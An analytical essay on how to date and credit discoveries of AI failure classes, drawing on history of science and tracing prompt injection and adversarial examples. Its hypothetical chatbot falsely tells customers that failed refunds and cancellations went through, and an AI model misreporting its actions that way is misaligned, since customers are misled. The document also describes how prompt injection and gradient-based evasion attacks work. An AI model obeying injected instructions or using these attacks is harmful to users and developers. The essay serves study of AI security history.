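# Dating the first discovery of an AI failure class and attributing its source

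## What it means to date a discovery

An AI failure class is a kind of misbehaviour that recurs across inputs or systems. An instance is a single occurrence of it in one system. If a chatbot gives a lawyer a reference to a court case that never took place, that is an instance. The class is hallucination, the tendency of language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of writing) to state invented facts with confidence. Correcting the one false reference does not remove this tendency.

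Finding an instance of a failure is different from finding the class. Someone who looks up a court case that a model cited and discovers that it doesn't exist has found an instance. To find the class, someone has to recognize that a medical study invented by a different model would be the same kind of failure. A company's complaints file may hold hundreds of instances before anyone there notices that they belong to one class.

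Discovery dates matter because many general claims about AI failures depend on them. People say that a new model's failures surface within days of its release, or that the serious ones take years, and that laboratories catch most problems themselves, or that outsiders do. Each of these claims summarises a set of cases, and each case needs a release date, a discovery date and someone to credit. The claims can also affect decisions. A developer who believes that failures surface within days has a reason to test briefly and watch closely after release, and a regulator who believes that outsiders find most failures has a reason to demand that they get access.

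The discovery lag is the time from the release of a system or capability to the discovery of a failure class in it. Measuring it requires defining both release and discovery, and discovery is harder to define.

### The events that go by the name of discovery

"Discovery" can refer to any of at least seven events:

- The occurrence date is when the first known instance happened, whether or not anyone noticed.
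- The observation date is when someone first saw an instance.
- The recognition date is when someone first understood that the instance belonged to a general kind of failure.
- A private report tells the developer, or some other closed circle, about the failure. Before and after it there may be a long stretch of private knowledge, meaning awareness of the failure that a developer, tester or outside finder holds and has not yet published.
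- The public report date is when anyone at all could first read about the failure, in a post, a news story or a paper.
- A paper sets out the failure with a method and evidence. Sometimes the paper is also the public report, and sometimes it comes much later.
- The naming date is when the class received the name that people now use for it.

The finder is the person or organization that gets the credit, and may be a developer, a hired tester, an outside researcher, a user, an attacker or a journalist. Each of the seven events can have its own finder.

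In a hypothetical example, a retailer releases a customer-service chatbot on 1 March. The chatbot can cancel orders and issue refunds by sending commands to the retailer's order system. When a command fails, the chatbot sometimes tells the customer that the cancellation or refund went through.

| Date | What happens | Event | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | The chatbot tells a customer that it has cancelled her order. The command failed, and she never checks. | Occurrence | Nobody, though a server log holds the exchange |
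| 2 April | Another customer sees that his confirmed refund never arrived, and complains to the help desk. | Observation | User |
| 20 May | A tester working for the retailer reads forty such complaints, tries the same thing on a bank's chatbot, and concludes that chatbots of this design confirm actions that have failed. | Recognition | Hired tester |
| 22 May | She writes to the company that built the underlying model. | Private report | Hired tester |
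| 3 July | A hobbyist who has never heard of the tester describes the pattern on a forum. | Public report | User |
| 14 November | A university group publishes measurements on six chatbots. | Paper | Outside researchers |
| 6 February | A newspaper article calls the failure "phantom receipts", and the phrase sticks. | Naming | Journalist |

Counting from the release, the discovery took eight days, four months or eleven months, depending on which event counts as the discovery. The retailer and the users can both truthfully claim credit, because the retailer's tester was the first to understand the problem, while one user saw it first and another made it public. The hobbyist's post is a rediscovery, a later find of the same failure by someone who did not know of the earlier one. The disclosure delay runs from an instance, or from a developer's awareness of it, to the public report. Here it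 is 116 days from the instance of 9 March, or 42 days from the letter of 22 May.

These events can happen in almost any order, except that nobody can observe an instance before it happens or report a failure that no one has noticed or foreseen. A theorist could have described and named the failure, in which chatbots confirm failed actions, years before any retailer owned such a chatbot. The paper and the name would then precede the first occurrence. The developer's staff could have seen an instance in testing before the release on 1 March, which would make the lag from release to observation negative. If the customer of 2 April had complained on a public forum, there would be a public trace of the failure seven weeks before anyone recognised the class, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a complaint about one missing refund counts as a public report of a general failure.

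The dates are also provisional. A "first" is only the earliest event that anyone has found so far, and new evidence mostly moves it earlier. If an engineer later searches the logs and finds a false confirmation from 4 March, the occurrence date moves back five days. After the newspaper article, somebody may also remember that a telephone banking system confirmed failed payments in 2009, and call that the first phantom receipt. This is hindsight relabelling, which means describing an older observation as an early case of a class that people defined only afterwards. The description may be right about the behaviour, and it can supply an early occurrence or observation date. But it cannot supply a recognition date of 2009, because nobody had the class in mind then.

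### Finding that something exists and finding what it is

Historians of science encountered the gap between observation and recognition long before chatbots existed. Kuhn analyzed it using the discovery of oxygen, both in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and in "The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery", an article published in *Science* the same year.

Three people have a claim to the discovery of oxygen. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, collected it from heated red oxide of mercury. In 1774 he thought it was nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775, after more tests, he thought it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then believed burning things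 gave off. Antoine Lavoisier began his work after Priestley's experiments of 1774, possibly on a hint from Priestley. Early in 1775 he still described the gas as air itself in a purer state. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

Who discovered oxygen, and when, depends on what counts as discovery. If having the gas in a vessel is enough, then, as Kuhn pointed out, everyone who ever bottled ordinary air has a claim. If the discoverer has to know what the gas is, Priestley doesn't qualify, and Lavoisier's claim is open to question too, since he believed until his death that oxygen was a "principle of acidity", which is false. Kuhn's answer was that discovering *that* something exists and discovering *what* it is are separate steps, and that getting from one to the other takes time.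 One can safely say that oxygen was discovered between 1774 and 1777 or soon after, but any single date within that range is arbitrary.

In this report's terms, Priestley has an early observation date and Lavoisier a later recognition date. Scheele is a case of private knowledge, and Kuhn set him aside because his unpublished work had no effect on the others. But Kuhn also cited in a footnote a study of a lost letter from Scheele to Lavoisier. That study weighs Scheele's part differently, which shows that a private document can reopen a question of credit after nearly two centuries.

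Kuhn made an exception for discoveries that theory had predicted, and it bears on AI failures as much as his main argument does. Physicists had predicted the neutrino before anyone detected it, and chemists knew which elements were missing from the periodic table. Because the finders knew what they were looking for, they learned that it existed and what it was at the same time, so historians have little trouble dating the discovery unless records are missing. Similarly, when someone has defined a failure class in advance, the first tester to see an instance can recognise it immediately. Classes that nobody expected are harder to date, and they are also the ones whose dates people most want to know.

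The analogy is limited because chemists had to give up a theory of combustion to recognise oxygen, and very few AI failures require so large a change. A competent tester can sometimes get from one odd answer to a general pattern in an afternoon. In such cases, the period within which any choice of date is arbitrary is very short. Kuhn shows only that this period can be long, so its length has to be determined case by case.

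### Several finders, and a name for one of them

Three people had a claim to the discovery of oxygen, and the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that such competing claims are common. In "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), he explained scientists' fights over who came first by the way science as an institution rewards originality with recognition. That recognition is nearly all a scientist can own of a discovery, so losing the credit means losing almost everything. Scientists are also expected to be humble, which is why the claimants are often embarrassed by their own quarrels.

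Much of the evidence about firsts therefore comes from people with a stake in being first. With AI failures, the incentives are more complicated than in Merton's cases, because a developer could benefit from either an early or a late recognition date. An early date earns the developer credit for vigilance, but it also lengthens the disclosure delay and may lead people to ask why the company kept quiet.

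In his 1961 paper "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery", Merton made the bolder claim that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*). A multiple is a discovery that two or more people make independently, and a singleton is one that only one person makes. The essay also relays Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, who left a number of his discoveries unpublished, so other people made them again. While the earlier work remains unpublished, the later discovery looks like a singleton.

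Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science holds thousands of similar discoveries made independently, some at nearly the same time and others years apart. He cited a list of about 150 of these "multiples" that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922, and noted that the idea of multiples was itself one, since people had been arriving at it independently for centuries. According to John Hedley Brooke in the *London Review of Books*, Merton argued that discoveries apparently made only once, rather than multiples, needed explaining, and he explained them as multiples cut short by someone's early publication. His evidence included scientists' anxiety about priority, since people who fear that a rival will overtake them presumably have reason to.

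It is hard to say what would count against this argument if a discovery with two finders confirms it and a discovery with one finder is a multiple cut short. Clancy makes a related criticism in *How common is independent discovery?*, that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's show only that multiples are possible. The lists can't show how common multiples are, because nobody counted the discoveries that had one finder.

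The studies that Clancy gathers measure how often independent discovery happens, and the rates are low. In a survey of 1,947 academics in 1966, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said that it had already happened to their current project. Assuming that the average project was half finished, Clancy puts the risk at about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists confidentially deposit their protein models in a shared database before they publish, so duplicates that would otherwise stay hidden can be counted. Independent teams had converged on 2.9% of the proteins there. For American patents, the share is around 0.02%. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know will be big, and uncommon for the rest.

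Clancy also applies such a rate to a discovery that its first finder never publishes. If the chance that someone else will publish it stays at 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54 and 67%. As Clancy says, the rate may well change over time, and the calculation treats important and trivial ideas alike. Still, it gives reason to doubt that someone else will soon publish whatever one person keeps private.

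None of these rates carries over directly to AI failures. A very large number of people use the same released chatbot, and any of them may stumble on the same fault without having chosen it as a research topic. Duplicate discoveries are therefore probably more frequent than among papers or patents, but we would need counts of independently found flaws to know by how much. Until we have them, it would be rash to assume either that the first published finder was the only one or, as Merton did, that there must have been others.

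The name of a discovery can also mislead readers about who made it first. In a 1980 volume honouring Merton, the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed what he called Stigler's law of eponymy: "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." He credited Merton with the idea so that the law would apply to itself. The law is a joking exaggeration, but examples are easy to find. Georges Lemaître derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble did. Simon Newcomb stated Benford's law in 1881, and Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938. Halley's comet is named after Edmond Halley because he predicted its return, although astronomers had observed it since at least 240 BC.

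Few AI failure classes are named after a person, so Stigler's law applies to them only by analogy. Credit tends to go to whoever coined the term. A search for "phantom receipts" also finds nothing written before 6 February, because the hobbyist and the tester used other words. Someone who dates the class this way will arrive at the naming date, or shortly after it, and will probably mistake it for the date of discovery. To find the earlier reports, one has to search for descriptions of the behaviour.

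### Whether the date is a convention

A sceptic may say that a discovery date is only a convention. Kuhn lends this view some support with his remark that further research had made it harder, not easier, for historians to say when anyone discovered oxygen, and that a few of them had begun to doubt the question itself. The chatbot example also supports it. If a single history yields both eight days and eleven months, a claim that failures surface quickly seems to depend on the chosen definition of discovery.

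This objection is correct about the bare question "when was it discovered?" but does not extend to more specific questions, as patent law shows. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent a thing, even if somebody else had applied earlier. Since then the first to file has had the stronger claim. The same dispute can have a different winner under each rule. The choice of rule is a convention, which Congress changed, but under either rule the winner depends on what the inventors did and when, which is a matter of fact. When two applications claimed the same invention under the old rule, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to determine who had invented it first. Clancy cites a study of 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014.

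A discovery date likewise becomes a factual matter once someone has specified the event, the class and the admissible evidence. The event is one of the seven above, and the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how long customers were exposed to a fault needs the occurrence date. Judging how well a company's testing works requires the recognition date, and judging when a regulator could have acted usually requires the date of the public report. If a table uses the recognition date for one failure and the naming date for another, the two dates are not comparable, even if both are exact.

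The failure class needs a written definition, preferably one that stays fixed during the inquiry, because a definition that widens includes older instances. For example, "chatbots confirm actions that have failed" and "chatbots make false statements about their own actions" have different first instances, probably years apart.

A server log can show when a failure occurred, and a dated letter can show that someone had recognised the failure class by that date. A recollection years later is weaker evidence, because people who know how things turned out tend to overestimate what they knew at the time. Accepting recollections will usually produce earlier dates and more discoverers, so two careful people with different rules of evidence can disagree without either having made an error.

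With all three in place, the claim about the retailer's chatbot is roughly that a hired tester's dated notes show she had recognised, by 20 May at the latest, that chatbots of this design confirm failed actions. Older notes from someone else would show that she was not the first. If her own notes were forged, the claim would fail.

Part of Kuhn's difficulty remains, because recognition can be gradual. The tester may have become suspicious on 12 May but not been sure until 20 May. The accurate entry is then an interval, and whether its width matters depends on what the date is used for. Eight days of uncertainty matter little when measuring a lag of eighty days, but they would make it impossible to say which of two finders came first if the second had reached the same conclusion on 16 May.

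## Prompt injection: a private report, a public post, a name and a paper

Prompt injection is a failure in which a language model follows an instruction contained in a text it was only supposed to process. In the best-known example, from September 2022, Riley Goodside, who posted his experiments with language models on Twitter, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text was a command to ignore the instructions above it and give a jeering English phrase as the translation. GPT-3 gave the phrase. Goodside then added a warning to his request that the text might contain tricks, which the model must ignore, and got the same result. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reproduced both attempts and explained why they mattered to anyone building a product on the model.

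A translation service of this kind joins its own request to the user's text and sends the model a single string. The British National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that a model does not distinguish data from instructions inside that string. It only predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a username, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but in April 2023 he added to his post that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing designs. OpenAI already had one model that took the instruction and the input separately, and injected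 instructions still worked on it. The failure therefore recurs across wordings, tasks and models, which makes it a class.

### From May to December 2022

The earliest dated entry is a private report to OpenAI from Preamble, a Pittsburgh start-up that sells protection for AI systems. Preamble says its staff found the failure, which it called "command injection", while testing GPT-3 in early May 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) lists an email to OpenAI on 3 May at 4:11 p.m., OpenAI's acknowledgement at 4:41 p.m., and further examples sent on 4 May.

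Its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, described the early tests in *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026). In one, the user's text included an order for GPT-3 to ignore all its earlier commands and write a hateful story. In another, the testers asked the model to mark a list of sentences true or false, but also ordered it to mark one about a banana as false. McHugh wrote that the company decided not to share its exact methods because the attack was so simple and effective.

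On 13 May, Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether someone could do the equivalent of SQL injection to services built on GPT-3, "like, a prompt-injection attack". The attack would make the model treat its task as finished, then ask it to repeat its original instruction. The user did not report trying it.

Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) submitted *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* to a preprint server on 5 September at 20:29 UTC. The paper describes what they called a major security vulnerability in GPT-3. Seven of the eight authors worked at Preamble. Papers usually appear on the server a day or two after submission, so the public could probably read this one several days before Goodside's post. The server lists only one version, so the text was not revised later.

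Goodside's post dates from 11 or 12 September, depending on the time zone. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) gives the tweet's address, which contains an ID number that encodes the time of posting. That time was just after 01:00 UTC on 12 September, or 6 p.m. on 11 September in California. Willison wrote on 12 September that Goodside had posted "yesterday", which is correct in American time zones. A table in UTC would put the post and Willison's reply on the same day.

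In that reply Willison, a software developer and blogger, proposed "prompt injection" as the obvious name. He also got GPT-3 to reveal the prompt behind a translation request. Three days later a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Users quickly made it repeat nonsense, disclose its instructions and threaten the president.

On 17 September Willison guessed that the problem was "not going to be news to AI vendors". If Preamble's account is true, he was right about at least one of them. Preamble says it "declassified" its emails on 22 September. Late in the year, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) addressed the failure under its new name and separated attacks that replace a model's task from attacks that extract its prompt. On 5 December Selvi, writing for the security firm NCC Group, credited Preamble's co-founder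 Jonathan Cefalu with the first report to OpenAI and Goodside with the public release.

### How good the evidence for 3 May is

Twitter and the preprint server recorded the dates of Goodside's post and the paper, but no independent service recorded the date of 3 May. Preamble published the emails itself, after Goodside's post had made the subject popular. It profits from a reputation for having been first, since it sells simulated prompt injection attacks and licences for its patent on preventing real ones.

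Branch and colleagues wrote in their September paper that they "also submit a report of this vulnerability" to the OpenAI team behind the GPT-3 Playground, a web page for trying out the model. The paper was on the server before Goodside posted, so Preamble cannot have invented the report in response to him. The sentence makes a private report by early September very likely, but it is in the present tense and has no date, so it fits a report in August as well as one in May.

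The patent could narrow this down. Preamble (2024) announced that it had received a US patent on mitigating prompt injection and had filed a provisional application in May 2022. This first filing can set the priority date, the date the patent office uses to judge whether an invention was new. The office keeps its own record of that date, so changing it later is much harder than changing a date on a company's web page.

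If Preamble filed a patent application in May for a defence against the attack, that would be good evidence that it knew of the attack by then, but not that OpenAI did. The month alone does not show whether Preamble filed before or after the tweet of 13 May. Granting a patent on a defence also does not establish who discovered the attack.

OpenAI could settle the matter by confirming the exchange, but no public confirmation is known. The acknowledgement, if genuine, proves that the email arrived. Whoever sent the acknowledgement may have thought the examples were just a few more odd outputs from GPT-3, so 3 May cannot be treated as the date OpenAI recognised the class.

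Preamble's web page is also hard to date. One version has no publication date at the top, and another shows "March 2, 2026", which is more than three years too late. Both versions recommend NCC Group's guide of December 2022, so neither preserves the page exactly as it stood on 22 September. The best outside evidence for the page's age is Selvi's article, which cited it on 5 December 2022 under a title that already included the date of 3 May. The company's own paper had printed the attack's wording about two weeks before the "declassification", so the "declassification" was not the attack's first publication.

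Selvi's only reference for the May date in NCC Group's article is Preamble's page, which now refers readers to Selvi, so the article isn't independent support for the date. Other accounts have the same source or don't give one. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, a post on a security vendor's blog, presents Cefalu's report of 3 May as fact. Preamble also repeats the claim in a file written for AI systems, where it asks them to cite the company's pages when they summarise.

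An August 2024 copy of Wikipedia's article *Prompt injection* credits Cefalu with discovering the failure in May 2022 and Willison with naming it in November 2022, which is two months too late. Its reference list dates Preamble's page to 3 May 2022, the date of the email. By January 2026, Wikipedia's editors had softened the first claim to say that Cefalu "identified" the failure and reported it, and had corrected Willison's month to September. They have since moved the first use of the name back to the tweet of 13 May.

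The date of 3 May is probably right. The emails, the patent filing and the sentence in the paper are consistent, and nobody has produced evidence against them. All three come from Preamble, though. Outside bodies keep dated records of the patent filing and the paper. But the filing, which Preamble places in May, would not show that the company had told OpenAI anything, and the sentence in the paper doesn't give the date when it told OpenAI.

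### Whether the failure is older than 2022

McHugh argues that no one could have discovered prompt injection much earlier than Preamble did. In January 2022 OpenAI released its InstructGPT models, which it had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Before that, he says, a model simply continued whatever text it received, so it had no rules that an attacker could override. If he is right, the failure had been possible for only a few months when Preamble found it.

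The measurements only partly support him. In *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) describe tests they ran in 2022. Attempts to replace the model's task succeeded 24% of the time on the largest GPT-3 model and about 8% on GPT-2, from 2019. GPT-2 tended to write something related to the injected instruction without following it, as McHugh would expect. But the rate was 46% on OPT, which Meta had trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. The scoring may explain part of OPT's high rate, because the researchers counted a success when the output was similar enough to the attacker's phrase, and a model that merely repeats its input could pass that test.

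Selvi used a different method from McHugh and reached the opposite conclusion. He prompted the model to translate by giving it an example instead of an instruction, then put examples of another task in the user's text. The model stopped translating and echoed its input. Selvi held that any model that takes its task from the prompt is open to this. GPT-3 had been taking tasks from prompts since 2020, and someone may well have pasted in a text containing a command that year and received a strange reply. No record of this has surfaced, but if one did, the occurrence date could move back by two years.

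*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, a 2019 paper that Willison's post points to, describes a related attack. A universal trigger is a sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output whatever text the attacker attaches it to. A computer search finds these sequences, which need not mean anything to a human reader. In both attacks, a stranger controls the model's output by adding text to its input. But a trigger exploits a statistical quirk of the model, whereas Goodside's sentence worked because GPT-3 treated it as a request. Someone who had never examined a model's internals could write that sentence. Calling the triggers early prompt injections would be relabelling them in hindsight, and I think it would also misdescribe the behaviour.

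 Sandoval and colleagues add that a survey of attacks on language systems from the same year did not cover prompt injection.

### Instructions in other people's text

In Goodside's test, the person typing was also the attacker. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is in a web page or an email that the model processes while doing a task for an innocent user. In their abstract, they place this work among attacks that others had already introduced. Schneier (2023), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, recommended the work to his readers as a survey of prompt injection.

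It is arguably a new class, because the victim is now the user instead of the developer and the attacker may never touch the system. The attack also needs a model that reads outside material on its own. McHugh notes that the models of May 2022 had no tools, memory or internet access, so Preamble could not have observed the full attack then.

The mechanism is the same, however. GPT-3 would have processed the text that Goodside gave it in the same way if it had been a letter from a stranger. If the failure is defined as obeying instructions inside a text to be processed, the definition covers both forms, and "variant" is the better word. The variant still needs its own occurrence and public report dates, because the events of 2022 would give the wrong date for when ordinary users became exposed to strangers' instructions.

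### Four rules for credit

| Rule | Who gets the credit | Date in 2022 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to observe | Preamble's staff, provisionally | By 3 May | Emails that Preamble published |
| First to report privately | Preamble | 3 May | The same emails, with partial support from the paper |
| First to publish | Branch and colleagues, or Goodside on a narrower definition | 5 September (submission) or 11 September | The preprint server's stamp; the tweet's number |
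| First to name | @himbodhisattva, with Willison as the later, independent source of the name's popularity | 13 May and 12 September | The tweet; Willison's blog |

The first row is the least certain, because OpenAI's staff and thousands of users had access to GPT-3 before Preamble tested it. The second row could change only if someone found an earlier letter, perhaps in OpenAI's files.

The third depends on what Branch and colleagues had found. Their attack told the model to ignore its previous instructions and classify an item as something else, which is plainly the same behaviour. For GPT-3 they offered a screenshot in which the attacker's label led the correct one by nearly 14%. They then tried 40 such prompts on each of several other models and reported success rates of 42.5% on BERT and 67.5% on both RoBERTa and ALBERT. Those three models fill in missing words and do not follow instructions,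 so the results may only mean that nearby words influenced the guess.

Branch and colleagues presented this as a kind of adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model makes a mistake, and spent most of the paper on whether standard measures of text similarity could detect the change. Willison later told RedMonk that prompt injection affects the applications people build on language models, not the models directly. By that definition, the paper reported instances of the failure but didn't quite describe the class, and Goodside's translation request, which could have come from a real product, has the better claim to being first. By the broader definition, in which a model obeys an instruction inside the text it is processing, Branch and colleagues published first. The broader definition is preferable here because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has built a product yet.

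Few people noticed the paper. Its title and abstract never mention instructions, and a search for "prompt injection" would have missed it. Willison linked to it at the end of his post, though, describing it as a very recent paper on the issue. He did so after a tip from the Hacker News user upwardbound, whose profile lists Preamble as their employer.

Willison (2025) gave up credit for the name, quoting the tweet of 13 May on his blog and writing that @himbodhisattva had coined the term four months before he did. Preamble's term "command injection" came from the same comparison with SQL, so at least three parties had made that comparison within about four months. McHugh was still crediting Willison with the name in March 2026.

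Accounts from Preamble also differ on who made the discovery. In a comment on the writer Swyx's newsletter, Cefalu said that he personally was the first to discover the vulnerability. In a retrospective, McHugh credits "our team". The paper's statement of contributions credits all seven Preamble authors with the idea and Branch, who was at Tufts University, with the experiments.

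## Adversarial examples: an older literature and a moving definition

Branch and colleagues counted their attack on GPT-3 among adversarial examples, inputs that someone designs to make a model err. In the standard illustration, an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, labels a photograph correctly. Someone then alters the pixels too slightly for a person to see, and the classifier reports a different object. Researchers dispute who discovered this failure.

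People usually trace the discovery of adversarial examples to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), which Szegedy, Zaremba and five colleagues posted to a preprint server on 21 December 2013. They expected a good deep network, a model made of many layers of simple computing units, to tolerate small changes to a picture, since such changes cannot turn one kind of object into another. But when they searched for pixel changes that increased a network's error, they found some that were too small to see and could still change its prediction arbitrarily. The same changes could fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the fault was not limited to one badly trained model.

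A reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed Szegedy's paper in November 2014. In the online *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the speaker calls it the first paper on "what have come to be called 'adversarial examples'". The speaker may have written this after the talk, because the same introduction describes the slides as obsolete. The description is literally true, since the paper introduced the name, but that doesn't establish whether Szegedy's group was also the first to report the failure.

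### The older literature

In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, who study the security of machine learning at the University of Cagliari, called 2014 the wrong start date for the field and traced it back to 2004. They are arguing for the priority of their own field, and partly of their own papers, and they complain that newcomers keep rediscovering what the field already knew. This gave them reasons to prefer a broad definition of the failure, but it doesn't make them wrong, and anyone can check the dates of the publications they cite.

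Most of their early cases concern spam. A spam filter is a classifier that learns from emails already marked as spam or legitimate. A linear filter gives each word a weight and blocks an email if the total weight of its words is too high. A spammer can lower the total by misspelling words that count against the email and adding words that are common in legitimate mail, while keeping the message readable.

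Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated classification as a game between the classifier and an adversary, and built a filter that anticipates the adversary's best strategy. A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. They gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it, and tested them on real spam data.

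Spammers had found ways to evade filters before either team wrote about it. Dalvi and colleagues began from the observation that adversaries were already manipulating the data, and that a classifier's performance could fall rapidly after its release as they learned to defeat it. Nobody seems to have recorded which spammers did this first or when they started. The first occurrence must therefore be older than 2004, which is the date of an early paper about the failure.

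Biggio and Roli mention one earlier case, in which Matsumoto and colleagues made fake fingerprints from plastic-like materials and used them to mislead identity recognition systems. This is a weaker precedent than the spam papers. A good fake carries the pattern of a real finger, so a system that matches it to the finger's owner has classified the pattern correctly but mistaken the fake for a real finger. Such a system also may not need to learn from examples, since a program can compare two prints by fixed rules.

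Barreno and colleagues broadened the field in 2006 by asking whether machine learning was suitable at all in settings where someone wants it to fail. They distinguished attacks on the training data from attacks on the inputs to a trained model. A workshop on the subject followed in 2007. By the time Szegedy's group posted its paper, other researchers had been studying deliberate evasion for nine years, mostly in linear classifiers.

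### A near miss in February 2013

Around 2010, some researchers came to believe that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of changing one input feature depends on the others, so an attacker can't simply change features in order of their weights.

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, came close to showing that this belief was false. They presented their detector at a security conference in San Diego on 24–27 February 2013. It was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with a boundary, which could curve in the version they favoured. To test whether an attacker could get past it, they took the harmless file that the detector classified as harmless with the most confidence and copied all its features into the descriptions of 5,000 malicious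 files.

The attack raised the number of malicious files that the detector missed from 28 to 30. Šrndić and Laskov reported this as a success rate of 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a linear version to about 50%. They inferred that the original detector was robust because it was nonlinear, but admitted that they had no rigorous mathematical explanation. They described such classifiers as "almost immune to sophisticated attack scenarios".

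The inference was wrong. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack was strong enough to evade linear classifiers but not nonlinear ones, and that resisting a weak attack is little evidence that a classifier can resist a strong one. Šrndić and Laskov themselves later used a stronger attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

This case shows that dating a failure by the last test that didn't find it can mislead. Two competent researchers looked for evasion in a type of system that was vulnerable to it. They recorded two additional misses, but their paper concluded that this type of system resisted evasion. A historian who relied on the paper would say that nonlinear classifiers withstood evasion in February 2013, when nobody had yet attacked them properly.

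### One failure, two questions

Biggio and Roli recall that reading this paper made them ask what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. Their method needs only the score *g*(*x*) that a classifier computes for an input *x* before classifying it, where a positive score means "malicious". The attacker starts with a malicious file *x*₀ and looks for the file *x* with the lowest *g*(*x*) within a fixed distance of *x*₀.

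To find it, the attacker calculates the gradient of *g*, which measures how a small change in each feature affects the score, and then changes the file in the direction that lowers the score fastest. In a linear classifier, the gradient consists of the weights and is the same everywhere, which is why spammers could do well with a fixed list of words. In a nonlinear classifier, the gradient varies, so the attacker has to recalculate it after each change.

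In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), including Šrndić and Laskov, attacked detectors trained on malicious and harmless PDF files. The attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, because removal might break it. Five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear support vector machine almost every time. The nonlinear version was more secure but still failed as the additions increased.

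Small neural networks resisted the plain attack because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave no useful direction. The researchers added a term to the calculation that pulled the malicious file towards known harmless ones, and the networks became much easier to evade.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group was trying to interpret deep networks rather than evade them. To find out which features of a picture a network relied on, the group looked for the smallest change that would alter the label. They expected the change to show in the background or in the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

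Mathematically, they minimised the distance between the original picture and the altered one, subject to the label changing. Biggio's group had set a limit on the distance and looked for the most confident mistake within it. That suits an evader, who wants a wide margin because a file that only just gets past a detector will be caught if someone adjusts the threshold slightly. Minimising the distance suits someone trying to interpret a network, who wants to change only what affects its output.

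The difference also affects how easy the two finds are to date. Biggio's group was looking for evasion, so its find falls under Kuhn's exception for predicted discoveries. Szegedy's group had to realise that its unexpected result was a failure of the networks, not of its attempt at interpretation, and that may have taken longer.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, described the two discoveries as concurrent and acknowledged that Biggio's group had published earlier in 2013. Biggio and Roli also call the discovery parallel. Each side had something to gain from denying the other's independence, so their agreement is good evidence that this was what Merton called a multiple, a discovery made independently by more than one group.

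Goodfellow added that his own earliest written record of Szegedy's work was a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio, another neural network researcher. That would mean the work was known privately at least a year before the paper appeared. But he did not quote the email, so it is unclear whether Szegedy had found the invisible changes by then or was only running the experiments that led to them. There is no known record that old for Biggio's group. Its idea came from Šrndić and Laskov's paper, so the idea dates to around February 2013, or a little earlier if the group read a draft.

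The two sides still disagree about smaller firsts, such as who first showed that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that inputs designed to fool one model often fool another. Goodfellow credits Szegedy's paper with first observing this, while Biggio and Roli claim the first such experiment for their own paper. In that experiment, an attacker who had only 100 files trained a substitute detector, designed an attack against it, and evaded the real detector nearly as often as an attacker who knew the real one completely. Biggio and Roli have the better claim by publication date, at least for transfer between models of the same type trained on different data.

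They also claim the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear learning algorithms, but the classifier that mistakes an altered 3 for a 7 in their own paper is a *linear* support vector machine. The paper tested nonlinear classifiers on PDF files. A table of firsts that relied on the 2017 survey would contain an error in favour of the survey's authors.

### How far the date moves

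Goodfellow says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. At that time it meant inputs with a small or imperceptible change. Its use has since widened, and he notes that researchers have no standard definition. He now prefers to define it as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err, even if it is not a slightly altered version of a normal input. His example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material".

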